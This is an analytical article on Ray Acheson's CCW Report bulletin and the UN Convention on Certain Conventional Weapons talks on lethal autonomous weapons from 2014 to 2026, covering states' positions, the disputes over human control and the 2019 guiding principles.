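# Ray Acheson's CCW Report coverage of the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

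## What is the CCW Report, and which talks does it cover?

The *CCW Report* is a bulletin on the United Nations talks about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. States hold these talks under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), publishes the bulletin and released the first issue as the talks opened in Geneva in May 2014. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, lists Ray Acheson as the programme's director. Acheson has edited the bulletin and signed more of its editorials than anyone else.

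For most of its life, the bulletin came out daily during meetings. Reaching Critical Will (2014) published five editions on the first meeting. In *Third UN meeting on autonomous weapons set to begin*, Acheson (2016) promised subscribers "analysis and advocacy", highlights from the expert discussions and reports on side events, the panels that campaigners and institutes hold around the official sessions. An edition usually appeared the morning after the day it covered, so delegates could read Acheson's assessment before the talks resumed. For example, Acheson's *Laws for LAWS* (2016), dated a Thursday, covers Wednesday's debate on weapon reviews and accountability (LAWS is the UN's abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapons systems). The bulletin has since become less frequent. Reaching Critical Will (2022) still published five editions in five days that July, but Reaching Critical Will (2025)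 published one edition a week before the March session and another after it ended.

The edition of 13 November 2017, for example, opens with an editorial by Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want to outlaw these weapons. An article by Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada follows, on two open letters in which more than 100 AI researchers in Australia and more than 200 in Canada asked their governments to back a ban. The rest is a notice of two new reports from the Dutch peace organisation PAX and a flyer inviting delegates to a lunchtime briefing that day, titled "Rationale for Banning Fully Autonomous Weapons". The edition contains advocacy rather than reports of proceedings because the session had barely begun.

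The masthead that day, beside Wareham's *The urgent need to retain human control of weapon systems*, listed Reaching Critical Will as producer, Acheson as editor and WILPF as a member of the Campaign's steering group. It also included a disclaimer that the views in the bulletin were not necessarily those of WILPF or the Campaign. That disclaimer should not carry much weight, because Reaching Critical Will's *Preventing the development of autonomous weapon systems* describes WILPF as a founding member of the Campaign and counts the programme's daily report, its statements to meetings and its efforts to persuade states to support a ban as parts of the same work.

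### The treaty and its vocabulary

States adopted the CCW on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force three years later. Reaching Critical Will's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* describes it as an umbrella treaty, whose main text holds only general rules and whose annexed protocols each deal with particular weapons. The first three protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, and incendiary weapons. States added a fourth on blinding lasers in 1995 and a fifth on explosive remnants of war in 2003. The treaty's members are called "high contracting parties". A ban on autonomous weapons would be another protocol.

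The parties decide by consensus, without voting, so a single state's objection stops a text. According to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, the rule binds both the full membership and the expert group that discusses autonomous weapons. It even applies to choosing the group's chair. For 2022, the parties were to do this by a "written silence procedure", in which a name stands unless a state objects before a deadline (United Nations, 2022). A chair can put a text on the record without everyone's agreement only in a personal capacity, as the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch (2024) did with a summary of that August's session, which he submitted "under his sole authority". In *CCW struggles* (2021), Acheson calls the rule "consensus-as-veto", which implies a judgement on how states have used it.

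Two rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, come up constantly in these talks. Distinction requires fighters to tell combatants from civilians, and proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. Wareham argued in a 2017 editorial that no machine could fully reproduce the human qualities needed to apply these rules.

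Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human inputs". That leaves out ordinary armed drones, since a remote operator chooses the target and the moment to fire. States were still arguing this year over which verbs the definition should include. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair had put "identify" back beside "select and engage" in the draft. Some observers worried that this would narrow the definition, since a weapon would also have to identify targets by itself to count as autonomous.

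Meaningful human control is the campaigners' central demand, and Acheson, in *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity*, called it the main point of common ground at the 2014 meeting. In 2016 WILPF asked states to affirm that people must exercise such control over the selection of targets and over every individual attack. When the Campaign began in 2013, it wanted to ban weapons that select and fire on targets without meaningful human control, so the lack of control was part of the definition. Human Rights Watch (2022) starts with the wider class of all autonomous weapons and proposes a treaty that would prohibit those that inherently lack meaningful human control or that target people, and regulate the rest. Acheson's wording changed in a similar way, from "prohibition" in the early editorials to "prohibitions and restrictions" in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox* (2023). Applying the broad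 definition to the early call for a ban would make it seem that the campaigners wanted to outlaw far more than they asked for.

### The meetings since 2014

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that discusses autonomous weapons, first met in November 2017, though people often date it from 2014. Acheson's *Red Flags of Automating Violence* (2024) makes a similar mistake, referring to "more than a decade of discussions and proposals in the GGE" when the group was in its seventh year.

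The talks began in 2014 as a series of informal meetings of experts. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the parties gave the second meeting up to five days "to discuss the questions" that the technology raised, after which the chair would write a report on the chair's own responsibility. The third meeting had a slightly larger remit, according to its UNODA page, because the experts could now agree on recommendations by consensus. They recommended a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons* (2016), Acheson welcomed this step but complained that the recommendations gave the new body so little to do.

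The parties made the decision that December at the Fifth Review Conference, one of the meetings, roughly five years apart, at which they take their main decisions. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) calls the group "open-ended". The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains that the term means only that every party to the treaty may take part. It does not mean that the group can continue indefinitely. When the GGE's mandate ends, it needs a new one to continue. A mandate is the agreed instruction that sets out what the group may do and for how long.

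Reaching Critical Will keeps a dated page for each year's meetings, among them *2016 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, *2021 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* and *2026 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*. Together with the UN's records they give this sequence:

| Date | Meeting | Place in the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 13–16 May 2014 | First informal meeting of experts | Discussion only |
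| 13–17 April 2015 | Second informal meeting of experts | Discussion only |
| 11–15 April 2016 | Third informal meeting of experts | Experts recommend a GGE |
| 12–16 December 2016 | Fifth Review Conference | Parties establish the GGE |
| 13–17 November 2017 | First GGE session | Formal discussion begins |
| 21–25 September 2020 | Only GGE session of that year | Russia later disputes its status |
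| 13–17 December 2021 | Sixth Review Conference | Parties give the GGE ten days in 2022 |
| 15–17 November 2023 | Annual meeting of the parties | Parties agree the mandate that runs to 2026 |
| 2–6 March and 31 August–4 September 2026 | Last GGE sessions under that mandate | Work on the chair's draft text |
| 16–20 November 2026 | Seventh Review Conference | The GGE's report falls due |

The 2020 schedule was unusual because the pandemic prevented the GGE from holding its June and November sessions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The September session went ahead in hybrid form. Russia did not attend and, according to Human Rights Watch (2021), later insisted that the meeting had "no official status".

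The 2023 mandate matters most for the later coverage. The United Nations' *Final report* (2023) covers the meeting that agreed it. *Time to Safeguard Humanity from Automated Harm* (Varella, 2025) quotes the core of the mandate, under which the GGE is to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", but not to negotiate one. The chair's successive drafts, which delegates call the rolling text, have a similarly cautious title, "elements for a possible instrument or other measures". States have therefore spent three years on treaty-like language without agreeing that they want a treaty. SIPRI (2025) called the end of 2026 a "critical juncture" because the mandate runs out just as the Review Conference meets. The parties set the dates of that conference on 12 November 2025, at an annual meeting that lasted 31 minutes, according to *Report of the CCW Meeting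 of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025).

### Who wrote which editions

Acheson wrote most, but not all, of the CCW Report's editorials in the first few years of the talks. In 2014 Acheson wrote four of the five, and Beatrice Fihn, a colleague at Reaching Critical Will, wrote the other. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Meeting of Experts 2015* (2015) credits Acheson with four of six editorials, plus one written jointly with Richard Moyes of the group Article 36. The Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams wrote the sixth. In 2016 Acheson signed at least five editorials at the April meeting and three more at the December Review Conference, the last being *Need more than "slow but steady" when lives are at stake* (2016). Josephine Roele wrote up that September's preparatory meeting in *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* (2016).

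The Campaign usually wrote the guest editorials. Its coordinator, Wareham, wrote the opening editorials for the November 2017 session and the session of 27 August 2018. The second, *Address killer robot concerns by creating new law* (2018), asked states for a negotiating mandate and a new protocol by 2020. Quotations from either editorial are Wareham's words, even where the citation reads only "CCW Report".

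Bylines are harder to establish for 2019 to 2022. Reaching Critical Will (2019) lists that year's eight editions only by title and date, and its 2020 page offers a subscription to the bulletin without naming a writer. Acheson's name is on the 2021 editorials from August, beginning with *Convergence against killer robots* (2021), to the Review Conference in December. The 2022 index gives no authors, but SIPRI attributes the 28 July edition and "Road to nowhere", published a day later, to Acheson.

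Laura Varella, now the coordinator of Reaching Critical Will, then gradually took over the work. In 2023, Varella covered a February call in *Report on the GGE Virtual Informal Consultation* (2023), Acheson wrote the March and May editions, and the two shared the November edition, *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (2023). In 2024, Acheson wrote the first edition and Varella the other three, including *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (2024). Varella wrote the February and November editions in 2025. Acheson returned for the first edition of 2026, on 28 January, and Varella covered the March session in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (2026). Acheson's own reporting is therefore extensive for the years up to 2023 but sparse on the rolling text, which Varella mostly covered.

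### A participant's record

Reaching Critical Will lists Acheson as a speaker for WILPF on 13 April 2015, and that morning's *CCW Report* carried an editorial by Acheson called "A chance to put humanity first". Acheson was therefore trying to influence the delegates as well as reporting on them. The bulletin is open about this and prints its affiliations and demands.

The extent to which the two roles mix varies a lot between editions. *Laws for LAWS* goes, within one paragraph, from reporting what participants discussed on Wednesday to claiming that all the challenges they raised point to a prohibition. The January 2026 edition is close to plain minutes. It goes through the chair's changes to the draft box by box and then gives the observers' reactions, with hardly any adjectives. It names almost nobody, using phrases like "some participants" and "one delegation", which makes it calmer to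 read but also makes its account harder to check.

Reporting from the venue also has limits, because some meetings are closed. Varella notes that during the March 2026 session, states held informal consultations without civil society on Tuesday and Thursday evenings. In December 2021, Acheson reported in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (2021) on a compromise text that delegates had worked out behind closed doors. For such meetings, the bulletin can report only the resulting text and whatever delegates choose to share.

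Other writers, including some of the bulletin's allies, still treat it as a record. Wareham (2015) compiled the Campaign's own account of that year's meeting partly from WILPF's notes. In 2021 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic drew states' positions from the UN's audio files and, in some cases, from the *CCW Report*. So when a Campaign document and an Acheson editorial agree on what a government said, both may rely on the same notes. The UN's online recordings are a better way to check.

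## What did states want, according to Acheson's reporting?

Acheson reported that a number of governments endorsed a ban at the first meeting, in May 2014, but that most preferred further discussion before choosing a course. Many governments insisted that people keep meaningful human control over weapons. Austria's delegation argued on the last day that weapons without such control already violate international humanitarian law. India called the idea vague, and the United States objected that it left out much of what people do when they develop, buy, deploy and use a weapon. Pakistan wanted a ban and warned that human control would be a weak position if states came to treat it as an alternative.

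By Acheson's account, the chair's report recorded only that many delegations found the concept useful and that others wanted to study it further. Acheson was therefore generous in writing that the report reflected an "emerging consensus" around it.

### Three camps by 2018

States divided into camps slowly. In April 2015, according to Acheson's *The ethics of action* (2015), Cuba, Ecuador, Pakistan and Sri Lanka called for a ban, China favoured precautionary measures, and only Israel suggested that the weapons might do some good. In November 2017 the Non-Aligned Movement, the largest bloc of states at the UN, supported a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. France and Germany instead proposed a political declaration, which is a public commitment without legal force. Acheson (2017), in *These are the droids we're looking for*, added that some supporters of a ban could accept a declaration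 as an interim step.

Acheson's fullest account of states' positions is *New law needed now* (2018), dated 30 August. In it, Acheson reported that the Non-Aligned Movement, the African Group, Austria, Brazil and Mexico supported a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. Ten states, most of them European, seemed to back the Franco-German declaration. Israel, Japan, Russia and the United States preferred to keep talking. Russia and the United States also rejected a treaty, a declaration and a code of conduct.

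Austria, Brazil and Chile also proposed a mandate to negotiate an instrument that would ensure meaningful human control over a weapon's "critical functions", such as selecting and attacking targets. The session ended after one in the morning with only a recommendation to continue the talks. Acheson (2018) reported in *Mind the downward spiral* that Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States had refused to go further.

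Australia therefore appears on two of Acheson's lists within a week, first as an apparent supporter of the declaration and then as one of the five. Both may be right, since a government can like the idea of a declaration without wanting the GGE to start drafting one. Other governments did change position. Ireland and Switzerland supported a declaration in 2018, but Acheson listed them among 23 states that called for a binding instrument in August 2021. Belgium changed position later, and was one of seven governments that formally proposed negotiations on a protocol in October 2026, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026).

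China's position is the hardest to classify. Human Rights Watch (2018) counted it among 26 countries calling for a ban, but noted that its call covered "use only", which would leave China free to develop and build the weapons. In *This cannot be kicked down the road any further*, Acheson (2019) named China as one of seven states trying to weaken the GGE's report. In 2021, China was back on Acheson's list of treaty supporters.

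The main opponents have changed less. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that in September 2026 Lex International, a Geneva foundation critical of the opponents, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the main ones. India and the United States were the two states that hesitated over human control in 2014.

### Is existing law enough?

Acheson usually presents the opponents' arguments to rebut them, sometimes sarcastically. The August 2018 editorial, for example, describes the American case as a promise of "magical machines". When the arguments are collected from several editions and stated without the sarcasm, they make a stronger case than any single editorial suggests.

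The United States and Russia summed up their position in 2018 as "apply and comply". International humanitarian law covers every weapon, whatever the technology, so an indiscriminate weapon is unlawful whether a person or a computer aims it. Treaty supporters agree on this point, and the chair restated it in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires the protocol's parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Such a review can examine a particular weapon, including its test results and intended use, in more detail than any general treaty could.

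Some states also argued that autonomy could make weapons more precise. Israel suggested in 2015 that it might improve compliance with the law. By 2021, Acheson reported, Australia, Japan, India, Israel, Russia and the United States were all speaking at length about saving lives and reducing accidents. If they are right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Finally, opponents called new rules premature because states had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was or where it needed human control. Without that agreement, a rule could outlaw a useful defensive system and miss a dangerous one.

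Human Rights Watch (2026), a leading treaty supporter, told the chair in January that the first five paragraphs of the draft's main section "largely reiterate existing international humanitarian law". This helps opponents, who could fairly ask why anyone needs a treaty to restate existing law. Human Rights Watch concluded instead that the draft needed more specific prohibitions.

### Acheson's replies

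Acheson's best reply to the argument from precision is the appeal to human dignity, which the May 2014 editorial ties to the Martens clause. The clause is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian jurist and diplomat at the 1899 Hague peace conference. Where no treaty covers a case, it still gives civilians and combatants the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Acheson argued that these principles depend on human deliberation, and that a machine cannot understand the value of a life. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, had told the meeting that a machine's decision to attack was inherently inhumane.

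If that is right, better sensors make no difference, because the wrong lies in who decides, not in how often the weapon errs. Acheson's April 2015 editorial concedes that people break laws and sometimes place no value on human life, and claims only that they are capable of valuing it. The legal half of the argument is weaker, because the Martens clause names no weapon and sets no test for the public conscience. A government can accept the clause and still deny that it forbids anything. The chair's draft restates the clause among the existing rules and derives no prohibition from it.

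Acheson objects to national reviews because each state would be judging its own weapons. In *Towards a prohibition on autonomous weapons*, the closing editorial of the 2015 meeting, Acheson wrote that states would interpret the rules differently and would have to rely on hypothetical technical judgements. Reviews might also leave out ethics and human rights law. The editorial's better argument is that the CCW exists because states decided that the general rules of war did not deal adequately with certain weapons, so a party that says general rules are always enough has a hard time explaining why it joined.

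Acheson responded in August 2018 to the claim that a treaty was premature, writing that opponents had said the same about landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and that a preventive treaty has to come before the weapons do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offers a good precedent in the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before the weapons were widely used. Acheson's case against the political declaration is less convincing. Acheson argued that if there was too little agreement for a treaty, there was too little for a declaration, since the United States and Russia could block either. That is true inside the CCW, but willing states can sign a declaration elsewhere without anyone else's consent.

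Russia had been telling the GGE that humanitarian law was sufficient and that states only needed to implement it. Acheson (2022) gave the most pointed reply in *Autonomous weapons in a time of war* on 6 March 2022, ten days after Russia invaded Ukraine, arguing that the states that cite the law are the ones breaking it. Acheson listed what Russia was doing at that moment, including shelling cities and using cluster munitions, and added American bombing in Iraq and Afghanistan and Israeli bombing in Gaza.

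This argument is a strong reply to the assurance that governments will implement the law. It does much less to support a new treaty, because a government that ignores the duty to spare civilians could also ignore a rule on autonomous weapons, or stay out of the treaty. In one of Acheson's own examples, the editorial describes cluster munitions as prohibited under international law, but the convention that bans them binds only its parties, and Russia never joined. Parties can also leave a treaty, and ThePrint mentioned recent European withdrawals from the landmine treaty, over Russian threats, as part of the background to the 2026 talks.

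To support new rules, Acheson needs a reason to think that states would keep a specific rule better than a general one. The August 2018 editorial argues that treaties on particular weapons stigmatise them and bring the industries that make them under control. A ban can also be easier to enforce, because possessing the weapon is itself a violation. Judging whether an attack was proportionate requires knowing what the commander expected, which outsiders rarely learn. But autonomy depends partly on software, so an inspector looking at a drone may be unable to tell whether a person has to approve each strike. Russia's conduct in Ukraine is a good reason to distrust its assurances, but the case for a treaty also needs a reason to think that states would keep it better than they keep general rules.

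### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

By 2022 much of the debate was about what Acheson calls a "two-tiered" approach. A treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict how armed forces use the others, for example by limiting the types of target, the area or the length of an operation. Governments with very different aims could support this approach because they didn't have to agree on which weapons to ban and which to restrict.

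Acheson (2022) reported in *Mitigating risk means prohibiting autonomous weapon systems* that Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden wanted to ban lethal systems that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict them little. Ireland objected that declaring illegal weapons illegal would not fulfil the GGE's mandate. Pakistan considered it an open question whether autonomous weapons could be lawful at all, and warned that measures to reduce risk gave the impression that they could. In 2021, the ICRC, the Campaign and several states, including Argentina, Costa Rica and the Philippines, had asked for a ban on any system that targets people, which would prohibit many more weapons.

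Acheson describes this as a conflict between those who want to legalise the weapons and those who want to stop them, but that oversimplifies the position of some of the seven European governments. By Acheson's own account, Germany had objected in 2018 to any wording that assumed the weapons would one day be in operation.

### The disputes over the rolling text

The chair's draft of 18 December 2025 follows the two-part pattern. It would prohibit weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that armed forces cannot use lawfully for other reasons. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the rest, a phrase the negotiators substituted for "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch complained that the draft did not ban weapons that lack such control, or weapons that target people.

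Acheson covered the reactions to this draft at an online consultation on 28 January 2026 for observers (states outside the CCW, international organisations and campaign groups). Most observers welcomed the text as a basis for negotiations, but their approval does not show what the parties thought. When the parties met in March, they "once again expressed sharply divergent views", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

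The dispute over the word "identify" was older than this draft. An earlier version, quoted by Article 36 (2025), described systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target, whereas the December draft required a system to do all three. A delegate in a United Nations transcript gave the example of a system that might then fall outside the rules because a person identifies the target and the machine only selects and attacks it. The chair tried to fix this by adding that a system still counts when a person sets the parameters of the target. A few observers thought this inadequate, and they had a point, because setting parameters in advance is not the same as identifying a particular target.

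The chair also moved human judgement and control from the section on existing law to the section on duties specific to autonomous weapons. This bears on whether existing law is enough, because the move makes control look like a new obligation, which a state can more easily refuse, rather than something the law already requires. Article 36 had insisted in early 2025 that the link between legal compliance and human control in the section on existing law "must be retained". In March 2026, Varella reported, the United States would not accept the words "human control" at all and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

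The December draft asks states to prevent and mitigate bias "as much as possible", including bias in data sets. The chair had removed a specific mention of AI models, saying he did not want to limit the provision to them. Some observers wanted a stronger link to the rule of distinction. Bias bears on that rule because a system that tends to mistake men of a certain age or ethnicity for fighters will attack civilians.

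The last dispute was over an exception for training and countermeasures. Acheson reported concern about a loophole that allows "the development and acquisition" of prohibited weapons for these purposes. That is not quite how the draft reads, since it permits states to retain, acquire or transfer the weapons in the smallest quantity necessary, and applies the word "development" only to countermeasures. The concern still applies to the draft's actual wording. The chair said he had taken the exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but one participant pointed out that he had left out that treaty's reporting and transparency requirements.

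The GGE's final report, adopted in the early hours of 5 September 2026, left out many of the observers' requests. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the report affirmed the need for human control and judgement but dropped the references to design and development, ethical considerations and predictability. It blamed Russia and the United States, among others. The word order also changed, to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript of the session, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

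### How large was the "vast majority"?

Acheson often attributes a position to "the vast majority", but the position varies. In the November 2017 editorial, Acheson writes at the start that the vast majority of states are ready to take "some kind of action", and near the end that the vast majority of those taking part accept that some form of human control is necessary. In September 2018, Acheson reports that the vast majority supports starting treaty negotiations the following year. None of these positions amounts to support for a ban.

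The claim that states wanted human control is the safest, but only if it specifies "some form" of control. Support for a ban was always much smaller. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, counted 29 states in favour after Jordan joined them that August. Namibia became the thirtieth later that year. Stop Killer Robots (2019), then called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, counted 93 countries that had ever commented on the subject, so just under a third of them wanted a ban.

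How many states wanted a treaty in 2018 depends largely on how one counts blocs. Acheson relied partly on statements by the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group, but India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement and has been one of the steadier opponents of a treaty. The number of speakers also matters. Only 43 states spoke at the CCW's annual meeting in November 2019, so the "vast majority of states that spoke on the issue" in Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020) is at most a few dozen governments.

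The 2026 counts are more careful, though campaigners made most of them. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, checked individual and joint statements for support for negotiating on the basis of the rolling text. Its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 46 states at the end of 2025, 26 more in March 2026 and another four in September. Of these 76 states, 70 are parties to the CCW, a majority of about 55 percent of the 128 parties reported in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). However, the 76 had endorsed the text as it stood before the September cuts, and some of them had never explicitly asked for a binding treaty.

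During the Review Conference in November, the campaign published a higher figure in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 are parties, that is about three quarters of the membership. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) put support at around 100. The numbers are less contradictory than they look, because each answers a different question:

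| Date | Who counted | What the states supported | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Human Rights Watch | A ban (China on use only) | 26 |
| August 2019 | Acheson | A ban | 29 |
| September 2026 | Automated Decision Research | Negotiating on the rolling text | 76 |
| September 2026 | Automated Decision Research | A binding instrument, in any statement since monitoring began | 130 |
| November 2026 | Stop Killer Robots | A binding instrument, at the midpoint of the Review Conference | 98 |

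By November 2026, "vast majority" fairly described support for a treaty, though the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate one. The phrase was much harder to justify in 2018, when Acheson first used it that way.

Acheson also complained in 2021 that the most militarily active states dominated the discussions, which could make the majority hard to hear. Automated Decision Research's figures partly support this. At the March 2026 session, five countries spoke ten times or more, and three of them, Austria, Pakistan and Brazil, wanted a treaty. By the last morning of the final session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more.

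## How were the 2019 guiding principles agreed, and what does Acheson say they lack?

Governments agreed on eleven guiding principles, though they disagreed about almost everything else. The principles are not binding, and states affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's SIPRI chapter, *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, reprints the list, lettered (a) to (k).

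Three principles are about law. International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones (a). States must review the legality of new weapons (e), and should consider using the technology in "upholding compliance" with the law (h). Three more are about the role of humans. Humans stay responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (b). Interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use is lawful, and the extent of that interaction depends on the setting and on what the weapon can do (c). States must also ensure accountability, partly by operating weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control" (d).

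Principles (f) and (g) cover security risks, such as hacking and acquisition by terrorist groups, and the need to assess risks during design and testing. The last three concern the talks themselves. States should not treat the technology as if it were human when they write policy (i), and their policies should not hamper its peaceful uses (j). States also consider the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the subject (k).

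The GGE drafted ten of the guiding principles in August 2018 as "possible guiding principles", according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). In August 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction. The CCW's parties endorsed all eleven that November. The new principle became (c) and most of the others moved down a letter, so "principle (c)" in a document from 2018 means the one on accountability.

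### The drafting night of August 2018

By Acheson's account, few delegations had expected to negotiate principles, and nobody had agreed beforehand that the session would produce any. On the last day, a Friday, states began to realise that they were about to approve text that would affect later work. UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* puts the report's approval at 1.15am.

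Acheson (2018) writes in *Effectuating our intention* that delegations were already negotiating the chair's draft conclusions on Thursday and that some "essentially rewrote the document", so Friday's surprise can't have been total. Delegations seem not to have expected that part of this draft would become a set of agreed principles. The chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, had also introduced new terms late in the process, including "human agency" and "intelligent autonomous systems". A version of the second term remains in principle (j), which protects "intelligent autonomous technologies" without defining them.

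The United States and Russia argued that night that international human rights law does not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons. Acheson called this an "appalling" retreat from 2016, when there had been widespread agreement that it did. This matters because human rights law, unlike humanitarian law, also applies outside armed conflict, for example to police and border guards, who could use similar machines. Austria and Costa Rica insisted that the conclusions mention both ethics and human rights. The introduction to the ten principles refers to "relevant ethical perspectives", but neither it nor the principles mention human rights.

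Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico refused to accept any reference to the "benefits" of autonomous weapons. Acheson presents this as a successful stand, and the word does not appear in the principles, but much of the idea remains. The chair's draft had suggested that the weapons might help states comply with the law, and the line on "upholding compliance", now principle (h), keeps that suggestion in milder language.

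### How "human control" came out of the 2019 report

The GGE had only seven formal days in 2019, so its new chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, added three days of informal meetings. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists five versions of his draft conclusions between 19 May and 21 August. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) explains that the May version arranged new conclusions under the existing principles, and that in June the chair proposed making some of these conclusions separate principles. The eleventh principle probably came from that proposal.

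The phrase "human control" appeared in some drafts but not others. On 19 August, Asaro (2019), in *ICRAC Statement at Informal Consultations of the August 2019 CCW GGE*, complained that the current draft did not contain it. (ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.) The chair issued another draft that night. The next day Wareham (2019), in *Statement on Options for the Way Forward*, welcomed "the new reference to human control" in paragraph 24(d), and Acheson reported that the draft would have the GGE work towards common understandings of the concept.

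When the last meeting ended at 03:08 on Thursday 22 August, the text no longer contained the phrase. Acheson wrote that it "was removed early from the draft text" and that its supporters never got it back. But the chair had restored it on Monday night, so that can be true only of the final day or so.

According to Acheson, the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to every mention of human control, particularly in the new principle, but would accept "consideration of the human element". Principle (c) therefore refers to "human–machine interaction", a much looser term, since a person who only switches a weapon on has interacted with it. Under the principle, though, the interaction should make the weapon's use lawful.

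The American delegation preferred the term "human judgment". In a 2018 working paper that Acheson quotes, it argued that machines should "help effectuate the intention of commanders". But a commander can exercise judgment before launching a weapon and have no control over it afterwards. Wareham (2019), in *Be bolder to prevent a future of killer robots*, preferred "control" because it covers "both judgment and actions". Those who objected to "control" also had a reasonable point. According to the United Nations summary, many existing weapons do not allow supervision in real time, and there is always a moment after which nobody can intervene. A strict reading of "control" might therefore rule out weapons that armies have used for years.

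The United States' role in the deletion is well supported, but the case against the other three governments depends mainly on Acheson, who was reporting on the talks that week. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin attribute the deletion to the insistence of the United States alone. They name Australia as the other prominent critic of the term and put the United Kingdom among the states that suggested alternatives "in the spirit of compromise". The chair's summary mentions only "some delegations". France's inclusion is odd, as Acheson noticed, because its armed forces minister had said earlier that year that France would not let a machine "escape any form of human control".

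States removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase, but Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin point out that the final report still discusses which "elements of control and judgement" make up the human element. Acheson leaves this out, so the sentence "The final report does not refer to human control" is accurate only about the stand-alone phrase. In the early hours of Thursday, the American delegation also said it was open to discussing human control in future, and Austria, Brazil, Chile and Germany replied that they expected the GGE to do so in 2020.

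### The other omissions

Acheson criticized the GGE's August report as a whole, which includes the principles as an annex. Acheson found no mention of human rights or human dignity in the report, and neither term appears in the principles. The report mentions possible bias in data sets but leaves out an earlier sentence on gender and race, and the principles do not mention bias. Acheson also objected that the report gave no guidance for the legal, technological and military work meant to follow.

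The chair's summary of 8 November 2019, which did not need the states' agreement, is a useful check on these criticisms:

| Subject | Wording in dispute | Wording states adopted | Chair's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Work on common understandings of "human control" | "Consideration of the human element" | Many states thought meaningful human control necessary, but they did not agree on the concept |
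| Human rights | References to human rights law | "Applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law) | "A range of views" on its relevance |
| Bias | Bias "may diminish, perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias" | A mention of possible bias in data sets | Almost the full disputed wording |
| Next steps | Lists of topics for each line of work | Three headings without topics | No consensus on the details |

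The most revealing case is the sentence on bias, a problem Ireland had raised a year earlier. *Human control for human rights* (Acheson, 2018) reported Ireland's concern that programming could perpetuate and amplify social bias, including gender bias. In August 2019 Ireland and South Africa asked why the sentence had been removed when, according to Acheson, no state had objected to it, and they got no answer. Without the reference to gender and race, "bias" could mean only a technical error, such as a sensor misjudging distances.

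The chair's summary restores the sentence almost word for word and adds that such bias could affect compliance with humanitarian law. This confirms that Acheson quoted the deleted wording correctly and suggests that the chair did not object to it. The summary does not explain the deletion, but the chair introduces that whole part as points that "still require further clarification to be ready for consensus", which implies that somebody had reservations, though he doesn't say who.

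Acheson's and the chair's accounts of next steps are easier to reconcile. Acheson writes that the lists of topics vanished "sometime Tuesday night", and the chair writes that states could not agree on them.

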